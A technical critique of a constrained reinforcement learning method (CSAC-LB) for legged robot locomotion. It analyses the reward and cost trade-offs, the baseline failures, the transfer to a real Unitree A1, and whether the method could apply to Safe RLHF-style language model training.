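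At the higher speed, the SAC robot accelerated immediately, lost its balance and fell. This may be because of how the reward and cost are defined. A robot that stands still is 0.3 m/s below the permitted range in the slow task and 0.72 m/s below it in the fast one, so with γ = 0.99, standing still indefinitely gives total discounted costs of about 30 and 72 respectively. A fall ends the episode, reduces the reward by 800 and adds 10 to the cost.

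The preprint's text describes SAC's fixed penalty as a terminal reward of −30, but its settings list a weight of 30 on cost. The second version makes more sense for walking, because a robot at rest already violates the speed constraint. The table uses that version and assumes a cost limit of zero for CSAC-LB. It shows how much each behaviour would lose on the method's own training objective:

| Method | Standing, slow task | Standing, fast task | Falling at once |
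|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, weight of 30 | 900 | 2,160 | 1,100 |
| CSAC-LB, μ = 2 | 59 | 143 | 819 |

Under SAC's objective, falling is worse than standing in the slow task but better in the fast one, so an agent that throws itself to the ground at the higher speed may be doing what its objective rewards. CSAC-LB puts a lower weight on cost, which makes standing much better than falling at both speeds.

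The same calculation quantifies how CSAC-LB depends on the scale of the rewards. Walking within the speed range has almost no cost but uses energy, which lowers the reward. It beats standing only if its total discounted energy use is less than 59 in the slow task (about 0.6 per step) or 143 in the fast one (about 1.4 per step).

These numbers suggest a missing baseline, SAC with a fixed weight of 2 on cost, which would score standing and falling almost exactly as CSAC-LB does, without a barrier. The penalty of 30 came from other researchers' earlier work and may have suited these tasks badly. On PointGoal, a penalty of 30 for a single collision would exceed the return of about 24 that CSPO earned over a whole episode of the related Safety-Gymnasium task, so it is not surprising that an agent does not move. Part of CSAC-LB's advantage over SAC may therefore come from a better choice of weight.

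SAC-Lagrangian kept the robot in its starting pose at both speeds. Zhang and colleagues call this policy conservative and say it avoids the penalty for ending an episode early, which is plausible because learning to walk involves many falls. But standing still violates the speed constraint at every step. Unless the cost limit was very loose, the multiplier should have kept rising, so the rare violations that explain the decline on PointGoal can't explain this failure.

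WCSAC ran into numerical errors at the higher speed while computing gradients, and some of its runs stopped after about 20% of training. Zhang and colleagues re-implemented all the baselines and do not say what caused the errors. The errors are evidence against their version of WCSAC, but we can infer little from them about how a risk-averse multiplier would have performed if training had finished.

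The preprint comes closest to showing recovery from a violation in a plot of return against cost for evaluation episodes in the slow task. CSAC-LB's results stay near zero cost for longer than those of SAC and WCSAC, which alternate between better and worse combinations of reward and cost. This suggests that CSAC-LB learns more steadily near the limit. However, the plot doesn't show how long each violation lasted, and the policies differed in how far they strayed.

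### From the simulator to the real robot

Zhang and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real Unitree A1 without further training. They had randomly varied properties of the simulation during training so that the policies would not depend on one set of conditions. Only the CSAC-LB policy produced normal walking on the real robot.

SAC-Lagrangian had already failed to walk in simulation, so its failure on the robot adds little. SAC and WCSAC are more informative comparisons because both had learned reasonable slow-speed policies in simulation but still failed on the robot. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that exploring the safety boundary makes a policy more robust. They may be right, but the preprint doesn't report the number of trials or the success rate for the robot, and a difference between individual policies could produce the same result.

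The preprint reports no measured speeds, so the trial also doesn't show that the robot kept to its speed limits. The simulator did not reproduce the robot's rubber feet accurately, so the policy used less force than the real robot needed to accelerate. In the fast gait, the robot could not gain much speed by jumping forward, though it had in simulation, and it may well have moved more slowly than the constraint allowed.

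The policy did not change once it was on the robot, so the trial tests transfer rather than recovery during learning. Testing recovery on a real robot would mean accepting more violations while the policy improved.

### What changed in the journal version

In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that CSAC-LB significantly outperforms its baselines in extensive experiments on control tasks, with consistently high returns and strict adherence to the constraints. They also list overly conservative policies among the problems they set out to solve, which fits the motionless agents in the preprint.

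The journal version uses the larger of two cost critics' estimates. The preprint also trains two cost critics but does not specify which estimate it uses, only that their training follows standard SAC. SAC usually takes the smaller of two reward estimates to avoid optimism, but taking the smaller cost estimate would make violations look milder than they are. The preprint's results may therefore understate what the later algorithm can do.

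The new critics also make it harder to attribute any improvement to the barrier alone. Separating the two effects would require testing SAC-Lagrangian with the same pessimistic critics.

### Constrained training of language models

Constrained reinforcement learning also applies to language models. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is, then used an adaptive multiplier to balance the two scores while fine-tuning a language model. That work, an early example of the Lagrangian approach, did not test a smoothed barrier. CSAC-LB's published evidence comes from control tasks, so it doesn't show whether such a barrier would bring a language model's average harm score back below a limit it had exceeded.

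The method would also need changes to work on a language model. CSAC-LB needs continuous actions, such as joint positions, to get a gradient from its cost critic, but a language model chooses from a fixed set of words and word fragments. A learned harm score has no natural unit, so a slope of 2 could be far too weak for one scoring model and excessive for another. Rare violations would remain a problem, because many batches might contain no harmful response.
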